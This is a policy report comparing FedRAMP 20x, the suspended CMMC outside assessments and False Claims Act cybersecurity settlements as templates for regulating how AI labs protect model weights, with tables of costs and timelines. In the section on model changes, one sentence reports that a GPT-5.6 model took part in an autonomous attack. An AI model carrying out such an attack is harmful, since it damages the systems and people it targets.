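In December 2024, FedRAMP moved nearly all of its staff onto the backlog. Its board also let reviewers stop trying to eliminate a service's risks themselves and just check that agencies had the information they needed to judge those risks. By June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) was reporting that authorization took 30 days or less from submission. It completed 131 Rev5 authorizations that fiscal year, after little more than 350 in the program's first 13 years.

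It is hard to know how much of this gain came from working harder and how much from reviewing less. A regulator that wanted to repeat it for AI labs would need to know, because a narrower review only makes sense if someone else examines the risks.

The table separates official times from industry estimates. The Business Software Alliance is a trade group whose members wanted faster approvals. Schellman is an accounting firm that assesses cloud companies. Schellman's estimate appears in FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.

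| Period measured | Time | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Rev5 process, once a company had a sponsor, late 2024 | 2 to 3 years | FedRAMP |
| Final authorization, late 2024 | More than 1 year, at times nearly 2 | FedRAMP |
| Review of a new product, 2023 | 12 to 18 months | Business Software Alliance |
| Approval of a significant change to an authorized service, 2023 | 4 to 12 months | Business Software Alliance |
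| FedRAMP's review of a submitted package, June 2025 | 30 days or less | FedRAMP |
| Whole process at Rev5 High, 2026 | A couple of years | Schellman |

The 30 days begin when FedRAMP receives the package. If a company spends 18 months finding a sponsor, writing its plan and going through the assessment, cutting the final review from 15 months to one shortens the process from 33 months to 19. Most of the remaining time is outside FedRAMP's control.

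### What authorization costs

Good cost figures are scarcer. GAO reported in January 2024 that estimates from selected agencies and providers ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted different things. In January 2026, FedRAMP asked for comments on a proposal about reporting assessment costs, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). A government that plans to charge labs for a similar process should decide from the start which costs the labs must record.

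Companies seeking FedRAMP authorization pay for more than the assessment. FedRAMP itself says its rules had effectively forced companies to build separate government versions of their products, which were more expensive and worse than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a separate government version. An AI lab that built one would also be putting a copy of its model weights on another set of servers, so a rule meant to improve security could create another place to steal them from.

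### How 20x works

The General Services Administration announced 20x in March 2025. Under 20x, a provider applies to FedRAMP without a sponsor and demonstrates a set of security outcomes called Key Security Indicators (KSIs). It chooses how to demonstrate each outcome and builds automated checks where it can. A 3PAO examines the checks, FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service, and each agency still decides for itself whether to use it.

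The provider publishes the results in a "trust center", a website where agencies can see the current evidence. Much of this evidence is machine-readable, so an agency's software can process it directly. FedRAMP calls the repeated checking persistent validation.

One indicator concerns restricting network traffic. The table shows how an imaginary provider with 1,200 servers might deal with it on each path.

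| | Rev5 | 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's evidence | A passage in the security plan explaining that firewalls block all traffic except what an approved rule allows | A program that reads the firewall settings of all 1,200 servers every hour, with its results |
| Assessor's work | Inspecting the settings on a sample of servers | Reading the program's code and confirming that it reports a failure when it should |
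| What an agency can see | The findings of the last yearly assessment | 1,197 servers pass; the three that fail, with the time of the check |
| An engineer opens a server to the internet by mistake | The mistake may last until a scan or the next assessment | The server fails the check within an hour |

The automated version is better at catching mistakes like the engineer's, but it can only check the systems the provider lists. If the provider forgot to list 50 other servers, the program could report a perfect score even if all 50 were exposed. It would also miss the researcher in the earlier example who slowly copied a model to an approved storage company, because every firewall would have the right settings.

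A lab could apply the same technique to its weights. A program could search the lab's storage every hour for files large enough to hold the model, and compare their locations with the register of approved copies. The assessor would have to confirm that the program could access all of the storage, including researchers' laptops.

### The pilots

FedRAMP first tested 20x on services at the Low level. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says the program received 26 complete packages between 30 May and 18 August 2025, more than it expected. The first four authorizations, in July, went to Flock Safety, InfusionPoints, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta. FedRAMP had reviewed only 13 packages when the phase ended in September, and a government shutdown from 1 October to mid-November then stopped its meetings with providers.

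FedRAMP's review of fiscal 2025 lists 27 submissions and 13 authorizations, while the recap lists 26 complete packages and 13 finished reviews. The extra submission may have been incomplete, or it may have arrived outside the summer window, as FedRAMP allowed for some AI services. The 13 authorizations and the 13 finished reviews probably cover the same companies. If so, every package that FedRAMP finished reviewing in that period passed, though it may have left the weaker ones until later.

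MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that 26 companies received pilot certifications before the final rules. That total covers both phases of the pilot, so it is a coincidence that the number of Phase 1 packages was also 26. Will reported a similar total in early November 2026, with 12 pilot certifications at the old Low level and about 14 at Moderate.

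In Phase 2, FedRAMP tested the Moderate level from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. It admitted only companies that had passed Phase 1, prioritized AI services, and a few kinds of tools it considered critical. In its recap, FedRAMP (2026) counted 14 qualifying submissions. Three companies chosen by early December (Confluent, Meridian and Paramify) received their authorizations on 6 March, and six more had received theirs by 27 April.

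Three months is fast for a Moderate authorization, but these companies had unusual help. FedTech reports that each of the first three spent five to six hours with FedRAMP's leaders before submitting, and all three had been through the process once already. A newcomer would probably take longer.

The recaps also say that, with few rules on format, Phase 1 submissions ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing", and that Phase 2 assessors were unsure how deeply to test. FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when providers had clearly defined what counted as a failure and the assessor had reviewed the code behind the checks. Both would be sensible requirements for a lab.

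### The 2026 rules and the first results

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June, and they took effect on 4 July. Class A is the new entry level below Classes B, C and D (formerly Low, Moderate and High). It builds on an outside audit that the company already has. The first kind FedRAMP accepts is a SOC 2 Type II audit, which covers a period of months. But no company in the Phase 1 pilot had wanted to reuse its SOC 2 results.

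The rules also change what companies with Rev5 certifications have to do. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, a record of the provider's actual security decisions replaces the system security plan. Broader duties to find and fix weaknesses replace the monthly scanning routine, and a list of "accepted weaknesses" replaces the old plans for fixing them later. FedRAMP explains that providers mostly used those plans to put up with a weakness for a long time. Providers must also report on their certification every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

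FedRAMP opened its Class A pipeline to all companies on 3 August 2026 and its Class B and C pipelines on 31 August, according to *Propelling Change* (FedRAMP, 2026). It had hoped to open the Low and Moderate levels by January 2026 (FedRAMP, 2025), so the program was about seven months late. On 10 August, it also opened a temporary Rev5 route for companies that had lost their sponsors.

The new rules become mandatory for everyone in the program on 1 January 2027, with grace periods for some requirements. FedRAMP will keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028, so agencies will have to handle both kinds of evidence for two more years. When Thompson spoke in the spring of 2026, most agencies had never reviewed a 20x package.

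The first Class A certification came on 25 August, 22 days after the Class A pipeline opened. Will counted seven by 3 November. Perplexity announced its full Class C certification on 28 October, 58 days after the Class C pipeline opened. MeriTalk reports that nearly 100 companies had entered the wider pipeline, but some may still be preparing their evidence. It is too early to say whether FedRAMP can keep its 30-day promise once most of these companies submit.

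FedRAMP has meanwhile become stricter about a much simpler requirement, that providers answer security emails from the government. In a July 2026 test, 652 services responded and 10 did not, and FedRAMP began steps towards revoking those 10 certifications (FedRAMP, 2026). A lab's regulator should run the same easy test, because a lab that ignores a warning about an attack can't act on it.

### The priority track for AI

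In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing chatbots that federal employees would use routinely. To qualify, a provider needed evidence of demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers (FedRAMP, 2025). It also had to keep customers' data separate and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

ChatGPT Enterprise joined the priority list on 2 September 2025. OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November but missed that date, which fell during the government shutdown. In December, FedRAMP (2025) expected all three AI services that then had priority to finish in January. Perplexity had become the second of them by 19 November, according to *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, 2025). FedRAMP's public listing, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*,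 dates Perplexity's Low certification to 1 February 2026, 74 days later.

| Product | Status in late 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full 20x Class C | 74 days from priority to Low; about 11 months to full Class C |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 20x Class C pilot certification | Missed its two-month target for Low |
| Anthropic's own service | In the pipeline | Not yet known |
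| xAI's Grok Enterprise for Government | Seeking Rev5 High, with the Department of Agriculture as sponsor | A couple of years, by Schellman's estimate |

Perplexity, the search company, was the only company in the table with a full Class C certificate by early November. Agencies can also use some labs' models through larger cloud companies, which hold the authorization instead of the lab. Since 2025, for example, agencies have been able to use Anthropic's Claude on Amazon and Google platforms that have High authorizations.

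FedRAMP itself assessed the first three priority services, a job normally done by a 3PAO. This removed the usual conflict of interest, but FedRAMP also certified the services, under pressure to make them available quickly, so nobody independent checked its judgment.

A certificate applies to the service, and the lab can change the model inside it. Kelley (2026) reported on 4 August in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use GPT-5.6 models through the authorized ChatGPT Enterprise. One of those models had taken part in an autonomous attack weeks earlier. FedRAMP now lets providers notify agencies of significant changes without waiting for approval, which avoids the old delays of 4 to 12 months. An agency that wants to know whether a new model is more likely to misbehave will need another kind of evaluation.

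### What an approval covers at a lab

Under FedRAMP's newer scoping rule, a certification covers only resources that can directly affect customers' information. The table applies that test to an imaginary lab that serves agencies from its own data center. FedRAMP has not ruled on each item, so the less obvious answers are interpretations.

| Part of the lab | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' questions, files and stored conversations | Yes | They are customer information |
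| Servers that answer agencies, including their copy of the weights | Yes | They process customer information |
| System that installs new models on those servers | Probably | Someone who controlled it could install a model that leaks conversations |
| Master copy of the weights | Probably not | Copying it affects no customer's information |
| Training cluster and unreleased models | No | They don't handle agencies' information |

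The master copy is a borderline case because the test depends on the type of attack. An altered master copy, if installed for agencies, could put their information at risk, so an assessor might ask how the lab prevents tampering. The agencies would lose nothing if someone merely copied the file. A lab could therefore satisfy the assessor by verifying each model's digital fingerprint before installing it, even if 200 researchers could download the original.

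The priority track's one condition about models is that if a provider trains a model on a customer's data, the resulting model information can't leave that customer's environment without permission. This would protect weights an agency had adapted with its own records, but not the lab's original model.

FedRAMP also leaves the decision about risk to the agency that uses the service. This works reasonably well for the agency's own data, because the agency suffers if it chooses badly. A lab's customers have no such reason to worry about the master copy of its weights, so a regime for weights would need an official with the authority to rule a lab's protection too weak, even if all its customers are satisfied.

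### Criticisms of 20x

The program has few people to do its reviews. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (2026) reported that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The July email test covered 662 services, about 28 per employee. Former staff told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. FedRAMP said in 2025 that hiring and keeping qualified people was its biggest risk. It had nearly ten vacancies at the time and was adding five early-career technologists, some of them to help with the 20x reviews.

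The General Services Administration answered that FedRAMP has stronger oversight than it used to, and that the program's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. This division of labor is coherent, and automation should let a small team monitor more services. But ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to review services thoroughly themselves. If FedRAMP leaves the judgment to agencies and agencies rely on FedRAMP's certificate, the provider and the assessor it pays may be the only ones who have examined the service closely.

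The older process wasn't a reliable safeguard either. In ProPublica's main example, FedRAMP examined a Microsoft service for almost five years and then authorized it despite serious doubts, partly because agencies already depended on it. The case weakens the argument that slower reviews are safer. It also suggests that a regulator should finish its review before a supplier becomes difficult to replace.

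ProPublica also reports that FedRAMP encouraged assessors to share privately any concerns they didn't want to put in official reports. The General Services Administration said that the correct process is to record problems formally, and that professional auditors don't have an inherent conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them. The claim about conflicts of interest is hard to accept if assessors needed a private channel to be frank.

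Another objection is that a provider under 20x designs the evidence used to judge it, so it might choose checks it knows it will pass, as in the example with the missing servers. FedRAMP answers that written plans were worse, because they described intentions and companies rushed to finish them before an audit. It also expects competition to reward providers with better evidence. Competition may help where agencies compare similar products, but it would do little to protect model weights, because a lab's customers have little reason to ask about them. A regulator should therefore write some of the checks itself and run them on every lab.

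20x is also least developed at the level that matters most for weights. Its Class D, the equivalent of High, is not yet open. FedRAMP had planned to begin a High pilot between July and September 2026, but FedScoop reports that it later moved the pilot to the first half of fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2027. FedRAMP published draft requirements for cloud-hosted services in October. It concluded from Phase 2 that the indicators adapt easily to higher levels, but it had only moved them from Low to Moderate. High-level systems attract more capable attackers, who may know how to fake a passing result on an automated check.

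Not all assessors expect 20x to reduce the work. *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules*, by A-LIGN, a firm that sells assessments, says that automation makes the process different but not necessarily easier. A company has to involve its engineers instead of leaving the paperwork to a compliance team. That should be less of an obstacle for a frontier lab than for most cloud companies, since a lab has plenty of engineers who can write automated checks, though this would take time away from building models.

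## What CMMC costs and why its outside assessments were suspended

FedRAMP tried to speed up its approvals while keeping outside assessors. The Pentagon stopped requiring them for CMMC in July 2026, mainly because of the expense to small suppliers. Published estimates of that expense vary from about $102,000 to almost $600,000, partly because some count only the cost of checking a company's security and others include the cost of improving it. The suspension removed only the cost of checking.

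### Why the estimates differ

According to CSIS, a small contractor's three main costs for a Level 2 certificate are the assessment, preparing evidence for it, and fixing weaknesses the contractor should already have fixed. The Pentagon's estimate of about $102,000 covers only the assessment and the evidence. It excludes new equipment, security staff and network repairs because contractors with CUI have had to meet the underlying requirements since 2017.

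On the day of the suspension, the Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), the federal agency that supports small firms, estimated the total cost per certification at up to $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The release doesn't break down either figure. SBA's independent Office of Advocacy (2026) says it had already told the Pentagon that the Pentagon was underestimating the costs.

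| Source | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | About $102,000 | Assessment, evidence and affirmation for a small company |
| Lyndon Lattie, head of the five-person company SmartCert | Just under $200,000 (a quote) | Preparation, assessor and any fixes needed to pass |
| Jaworowski, a contractor | "Several hundred thousand dollars" | His firm's process, which took five years |
| SBA, self-assessment | About $388,600 | Total compliance costs |
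| SBA, outside assessment | Up to $593,800 | Total compliance costs |

MeriTalk reported Lattie's quote, which comes to almost $40,000 per employee, and Legis1 reported Jaworowski's figure. At the low end, the software company PreVeil told the Pentagon that it protects CUI for small contractors for less than $10,000 a year each. That price covers encrypted email and file storage. A machine shop would still have to escort visitors, train its staff and secure any other system that handles the data. PreVeil also has an interest in making compliance look cheap.

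A company's starting point can account for most of the range in costs. Suppose two machine shops with 30 employees each apply for a certificate. One has met all 110 requirements for years and pays the Pentagon's figure of $102,000. The other has kept defense drawings on its ordinary office network, so on top of that it spends $150,000 on new equipment and consultants, and $80,000 a year on software licences and monitoring. Over the three years that a certificate lasts, the second shop pays $492,000, and either owner could accurately call their total the cost of CMMC.

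Judging by SBA's two figures, a firm that no longer needs an outside assessor because of the suspension would still face roughly two-thirds of the cost. The figures differ by $205,200, or about 35% of the higher one. The comparison is rough because firms that qualify for self-assessment may differ in other ways from those that don't.

A fair accounting of CMMC would include both the cost of the security work and its value to the country. Defenders of the program argue that the work shouldn't count as a cost of CMMC because contractors were already required to do it. They are right about the law, but a shop owner deciding whether to stay in defense work cares about the total cost, and enforcing a neglected rule can raise that cost as much as passing a new one.

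Companies with cost-reimbursement contracts may be able to charge some CMMC costs to the government, while those with fixed-price contracts have to build them into future bids. In March 2025, Stacy Bostjanick, a Pentagon official working on CMMC, expected contractors to pass the costs on and was helping program managers plan for higher prices, according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). CSIS points out that a company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete, which favors companies that already hold contracts.

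### Whether there were enough assessors

The Pentagon's other main reason for the suspension was a shortage of assessors. SBA said more than 120,000 small firms would have had to comply under the second phase, with only about 100 approved assessors. These assessors are firms (C3PAOs), most of which presumably employ several people. The 120,000 also seems to include companies that could have assessed themselves, since the phase required either a self-assessment or an outside assessment depending on the contract, according to SBA's release.

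The table therefore covers three levels of demand. It uses GAO's December 2025 counts of 92 C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team. Each company needs one assessment every three years.

| Companies needing an outside assessment | Assessments a year | Per C3PAO | Per certified assessor | Per lead assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 40,000 | 435 | 63 | 138 |
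| 60,000 | 20,000 | 217 | 32 | 69 |
| 20,000 | 6,667 | 72 | 11 | 23 |

If an assessment takes a lead assessor two weeks, each can do about 25 a year, and all 290 can do 7,250. That would be just enough for the lowest row of the table. At 60,000 companies, the program would need almost three times as many lead assessors. Another 28 firms were in line to become C3PAOs, but they would have increased the number of C3PAOs by only about 30%, so there would still have been a shortage unless demand was near the bottom of the table.

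But assessors apparently had time to spare in the summer of 2026. Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026) says that many C3PAOs had had open capacity for months because contractors weren't ready to be assessed. Magna5 sells help with preparation, so it has a commercial reason to say this. Even if the claim is true, there could still be a shortage later, because companies that put off a three-year requirement until the deadline leave assessors idle beforehand and then all want appointments at once.

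GAO found in March 2026 that the Pentagon hadn't assessed the risk of having too few assessors because officials considered it outside their control. They expected to handle a shortage by waiving assessments. GAO said waivers wouldn't add assessors and too many could defeat the program's purpose. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks, and suspended the assessments four months later.

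A regulator could avoid the rush by giving each company its own assessment date. With 20,000 companies and capacity for 7,250 assessments a year, it could schedule about 6,700 a year, starting with the companies that hold the most sensitive data. CMMC's phases were based on contracts instead, so a company's deadline depended on when a contract it wanted came up for bids.

### From the July memo to the November hearing

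On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the memo that suspended the second phase. She called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). In a public statement, she blamed the combination of costs, too few assessors and complicated timelines for driving new and small companies away from defense contracts (MeriTalk, *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*).

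The memo also stopped Level 3 assessments, which the Pentagon's own staff at DIBCAC conduct. Program offices may now require only self-assessments, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input*. A shortage of private assessors doesn't directly explain the Level 3 suspension, and Level 3 companies hold the data that matters most. However, a company needs a Level 2 certificate from a private assessor before it can apply for Level 3, so the Pentagon couldn't easily have kept Level 3 assessments while suspending private Level 2 assessments. A regime for AI labs should not make government inspections depend on a private certificate.

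The department issued a request for information on the same day, with answers due by 14 August. The SBA Office of Advocacy lists the request's seven questions. In one, the department asked for the five most prohibitive costs or burdens of complying with "the CMMC framework and NIST SP 800-171 Rev 2". Because the department combined the two, it was harder to tell whether a respondent objected to the assessment or to the security requirements. More usefully, it also asked which controls had reduced risk the most, and which had cost a lot for little improvement.

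A task force was to review the program within 60 days. It first met on 16 July and included officials from the Pentagon's acquisition and intelligence offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House. DefenseScoop reported that Davies declined to name the members but promised to publish their report.

On 3 September, the Pentagon made the suspension a binding instruction to contracting officers. Six days later, with the review about to end, Davies said more than half of respondents supported the suspension and some reform. The department had also held listening sessions with more than 3,000 attendees, MeriTalk reports.

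More detail on the responses came out in October. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of an investigation by Federal News Network, says internal Pentagon summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Davies had said there were more than 1,100. The summaries may have left out late or duplicate responses, though that is a guess. DefenseScoop reports that some responses came from groups such as the Cloud Security Alliance, so even an exact count wouldn't show how many companies had a view.

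The split of respondents matters more than the total, because if only about half of the responses came from the defense industry, "more than half of respondents" could describe quite different levels of support among contractors. People who answer such a request also tend to have a complaint or something to sell.

According to Hive Systems, respondents frequently mentioned software licences, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty about what they had to protect. Some also complained about the price of outside assessments. Most of the frequent complaints are about costs that companies still have when they assess themselves, which weakens the case for suspending outside assessments in particular.

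The task force's options, which Federal News Network reported on 27 October, were milder than the July memo. In the short term, they included more consistent guidance for assessors and clearer marking of CUI. In the longer term, Hive Systems says, the Pentagon could give credit for work done under other security frameworks, change the time allowed for fixing gaps, and move to Revision 3 of the NIST standard. The task force also discussed restarting the second phase for a narrower group of companies. None of these options had been approved, and small contractors were still asking Congress for help with assessment costs at the end of the 18 November hearing. The Pentagon has not announced a date for restarting outside assessments.

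### The argument over outside checks

Davies's main objection in September was that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment shows only how a company stands on one day. She wanted a more dynamic program, according to SC Media, and complained that CMMC didn't explain how to make a manufacturing line resilient to attack. The Pentagon had given assessors similar reasons in July, including outdated standards and too much focus on compliance, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*.

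Outside assessments and self-assessments both measure compliance with the same 110 requirements on a particular day. She is right that a company can pass on Monday and misconfigure a server on Tuesday, but that can happen after either kind of assessment, and nobody outside the company checks a self-assessment. A lab could also satisfy an assessor and still lose its weights, as in the earlier example of the researcher who copies a model slowly. If the problem is that assessments go out of date, the remedy is to check more often, as FedRAMP 20x does with its automated evidence. The suspension instead reduced the checks and left the requirements unchanged.

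George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) argues for outside assessment because the government needs confidence in how contractors protect its data, and a company's own report provides less of it. CSIS cites a 2022 review by the Pentagon's inspector general that found all 10 research contractors it examined in violation of the NIST standards after years of self-reporting. CSIS also notes that stolen weapons data does the same damage whether it came from a small company or a large one.

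Assessors and security vendors made up much of the rest of the opposition. The Cyber AB, which authorizes the C3PAOs, described the program as industry-led and therefore the opposite of bureaucracy, but accepted that it should cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. In MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that contractors might think they were less likely to be attacked because a rule had been relaxed. He added that many had already made budget and staffing decisions expecting the requirement to take effect.

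Universities that do defense research asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026). Their request suggests that not all critics of the current program want weaker checks.

Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, surveyed contractors in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk reports that 78.2% were continuing towards certification or already had it, and 75% saw value in a Level 2 certificate beyond qualifying for contracts. About a fifth had paused their spending on certification. The first two figures are weaker evidence of voluntary demand than they look. The 78.2% includes companies that had finished before the suspension, and contractors who answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on assessments than average.

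The survey is more informative about pressure from main contractors, only 23.3% of whom said they were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors. Another 39.5% were still deciding. A small supplier may therefore have to buy a certificate that the Pentagon no longer requires. Some companies also want one for marketing. Brillient (2026), an AI company that works for the government, announced its certificate on 23 November and presented it as proof for customers.

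Canada is going ahead with a similar program. It plans to require outside assessments against 98 controls in selected defense contracts from spring 2027, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026). Canada also started with self-assessments, so it could face the same complaints when the more expensive outside assessments begin. If it doesn't, that would suggest that CMMC's problems came more from its size and execution than from outside assessment itself.

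### What security would cost a frontier lab

The cost objection is serious for small manufacturers. Mondaq's *The CMMC Pause, Supply Chain Chokepoints, And The Escalating False Claims Act* warns that compliance could take a crushing share of a family-owned machine shop's margin, and that the Pentagon could lose the only supplier of some parts. For a shop with $5 million in annual revenue and $400,000 in profit, SBA's highest figure, spread over three years, comes to about $198,000 a year, or 4% of revenue and half of profit.

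For a lab with $30 billion in revenue, the same bill would be 0.0007% of revenue. An assessment of a frontier lab would be far more demanding, but even at 100 times the price it would cost about $20 million a year, or less than 0.1% of revenue. The affordability argument that persuaded the Pentagon to suspend outside assessments therefore doesn't apply to the largest labs.

The expensive part for a lab would be working under the controls. Researchers may have to wait for a colleague's approval or be unable to run an experiment across two sites. The lab may need separate computers for sensitive work, and a new model may have to wait for an inspection before release. The table gives illustrative figures for these costs at the same lab, assuming it spends $10 billion a year on research and $6 billion on the servers that handle customer requests.

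| Cost | Assumption | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | 100 times SBA's highest figure, every three years | $20 million |
| Security staff and equipment | The figure used in earlier examples | $300 million |
| Slower research | The lab gets 5% less from its research budget | $500 million |
| Isolated computing | Research can't borrow idle customer servers, so the lab buys 5% more capacity | $300 million |
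| Delayed release | One month's delay to a model that would bring in an extra $500 million a month | $500 million |

The amounts are invented, and a lab could reduce some of them. It might lose only 1% of its research output once its engineers built good tools for working behind a hardened interface. But even a 0.2% slowdown in research would cost as much as the assessment. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a limit on outgoing data would be cheap or very disruptive, so any single estimate for SL4 or SL5 deserves little trust. A regulator could get better numbers by having a lab try a control on one research team for three months and compare how many experiments the team finishes before and after.

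Labs would probably object more to the delay than to the cost. A lab racing a foreign competitor could easily adapt Davies's complaint that the program was incompatible with rapid expansion. A regulator can answer part of this objection by inspecting where weights are stored instead of inspecting each new model. Once inspectors had approved a cluster, the lab could train and store new models there without another inspection unless the cluster changed significantly. Security inspections would then delay a release only when the lab wanted to put a copy somewhere inspectors hadn't approved.

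That wouldn't help with the daily slowdown in research. A rule that binds all domestic labs would at least stop one from gaining on another by skipping the controls, but it wouldn't bind foreign competitors. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is without the controls. A lab that is six months ahead might reasonably accept losing three weeks a year to security if theft would otherwise wipe out its lead.

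### Small developers and labs' suppliers

A small developer's position is closer to the machine shop's. Most small developers would fall below a sensible capability threshold and be exempt, but a company with $50 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold would, like a new defense contractor, have to pay for security before it earned anything from the work.

The Pentagon has tried a few ways of helping small contractors, and GAO reported how many used them. About 1,600 participants used the National Security Agency's free security services in August 2025, in an industry of about 200,000 companies. A pilot of a secure cloud for small companies' defense work had 75 participants, and the Army was preparing a marketplace for similar environments. More than 21,000 companies registered for free advice, but they still have to pay for whatever the advisers recommend.

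The secure cloud is the most promising of these for AI. A small developer could rent space in a cluster that inspectors had already approved, and the owner would spread the cost of guards and hardware over several tenants. But this would put several companies' models in one place, so the site would need stronger protection than any one tenant could afford. The owner would also have to prevent tenants from accessing each other's weights.

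Financial aid is another option. CSIS suggests 10-year loans for the one-time costs of CMMC, which the government could forgive if a company met performance targets, and says that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants. A loan suits a machine shop with steady orders but would be riskier for an AI company whose model may be obsolete in two years, so a subsidized place in a secure cluster seems the better use of public money.

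Labs' suppliers could face security requirements that their work doesn't call for. Under CMMC, main contractors have increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve CUI, in case it does later. CSIS fairly compares this to buying insurance, but the subcontractor pays for it. A lab worried about its own liability could similarly impose weight-security terms on a company that labels training data and never touches the weights. A rule should therefore let a supplier refuse those terms if it has no way to read the weights or to change who can read them.

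Suppliers that do need access could often work on the lab's systems. For example, an evaluator with 40 staff and $10 million in revenue might want to test a model's internals. Securing its own copy of the model might cost $2 million a year, a fifth of its revenue. The lab could instead provide a locked room and accounts on the protected cluster for perhaps $500,000, which would also leave one fewer copy to steal. Because the evaluator would depend on the lab for access, the rule should stop the lab from withdrawing that access because it disliked the results.

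## Penalties and the enforcement record

Now that the Pentagon has suspended CMMC's outside assessments, the main risk for a contractor that exaggerates its security is a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department uses the law against companies that bill the government while ignoring the security terms in their contracts. FedRAMP's main sanction is to withdraw a cloud service's authorization. DORA's overseers can impose daily penalties on a supplier that doesn't cooperate.

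### How a missing control becomes a false claim

A case starts with a duty in a contract, usually the 7012 clause. The government must show that the company knew it wasn't meeting the duty, or recklessly avoided finding out, and asked for payment anyway. The government doesn't have to show that data was stolen, but under a 2016 Supreme Court decision it must show that the broken requirement mattered to its decision to pay.

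A company that loses a False Claims Act case owes triple damages plus penalties, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement*. In 2025, the penalty was roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per false claim. A private person who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered, according to King & Spalding. If the Justice Department takes over the case, the whistleblower normally gets 15% to 25%.

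Suppose a company sends the Pentagon 20 invoices totaling $10 million, knowing it lacks encryption the contract requires. If a court values the missing security at $1 million, the company owes $3 million in damages and between $280,000 and $580,000 in penalties. If the court decides the government got nothing of value, the damages alone could be $30 million. Few companies have wanted to take that risk. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) notes that nearly all have settled.

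A company that did fight a claim could argue that the requirement can't matter much if the Pentagon keeps paying suppliers it knows to be non-compliant. DIBCAC's statement that only a quarter of the companies it assessed complied would support that argument. The CMMC suspension helps less because it left the 7012 clause in force. Mondaq warns that an inaccurate self-assessment can still support a claim.

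Subcontractors can be liable too. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining company, supplied parts to the Pentagon's main contractors. It paid $421,234 over allegations that it failed to protect drawings of the parts and so caused false claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. A cloud partner that stored a lab's weights under a government contract could face a similar case.

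### MORSECORP and ILC

MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a security score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the correct score was minus 142, but MORSECORP did not correct the score in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena.

According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company also admitted that it had used an email host for more than four years without making sure the host met FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent requirements. Until January 2021 it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. It settled in March 2025, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

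The 11 months were probably the most damaging part of the case. A company can misread some of the 110 requirements and honestly report the wrong score, but MORSECORP couldn't claim ignorance after the consultant told it the score was wrong.

ILC Dover, known for making NASA's spacesuits, and its sister company ILC Astrospace agreed to the largest settlement so far, $13 million, on 3 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) sets out five alleged failings between January 2018 and October 2024:

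- The companies had no proper security plan for most of the period.
- They hadn't fully implemented the controls in NIST's standards.
- For several years they had no adequate plan for fixing the gaps.
- ILC Astrospace posted no self-assessment, and ILC Dover's didn't follow the Pentagon's method.
- From February 2023, they stored sensitive data with a cloud provider without checking that it met FedRAMP Moderate or equivalent requirements.

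Consultants told ILC in 2018 and 2024 that dozens of controls were missing. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the gaps would have produced scores of minus 59 and 21. The government identified no breach, and ILC didn't admit liability.

ILC's former security director brought the case and will receive $2.35 million. He also claimed that ILC fired him for raising the problems, and the company appears to have settled that claim for $180,000. His lawsuit originally named a C3PAO that had done work for ILC, but the claims against it were dropped.

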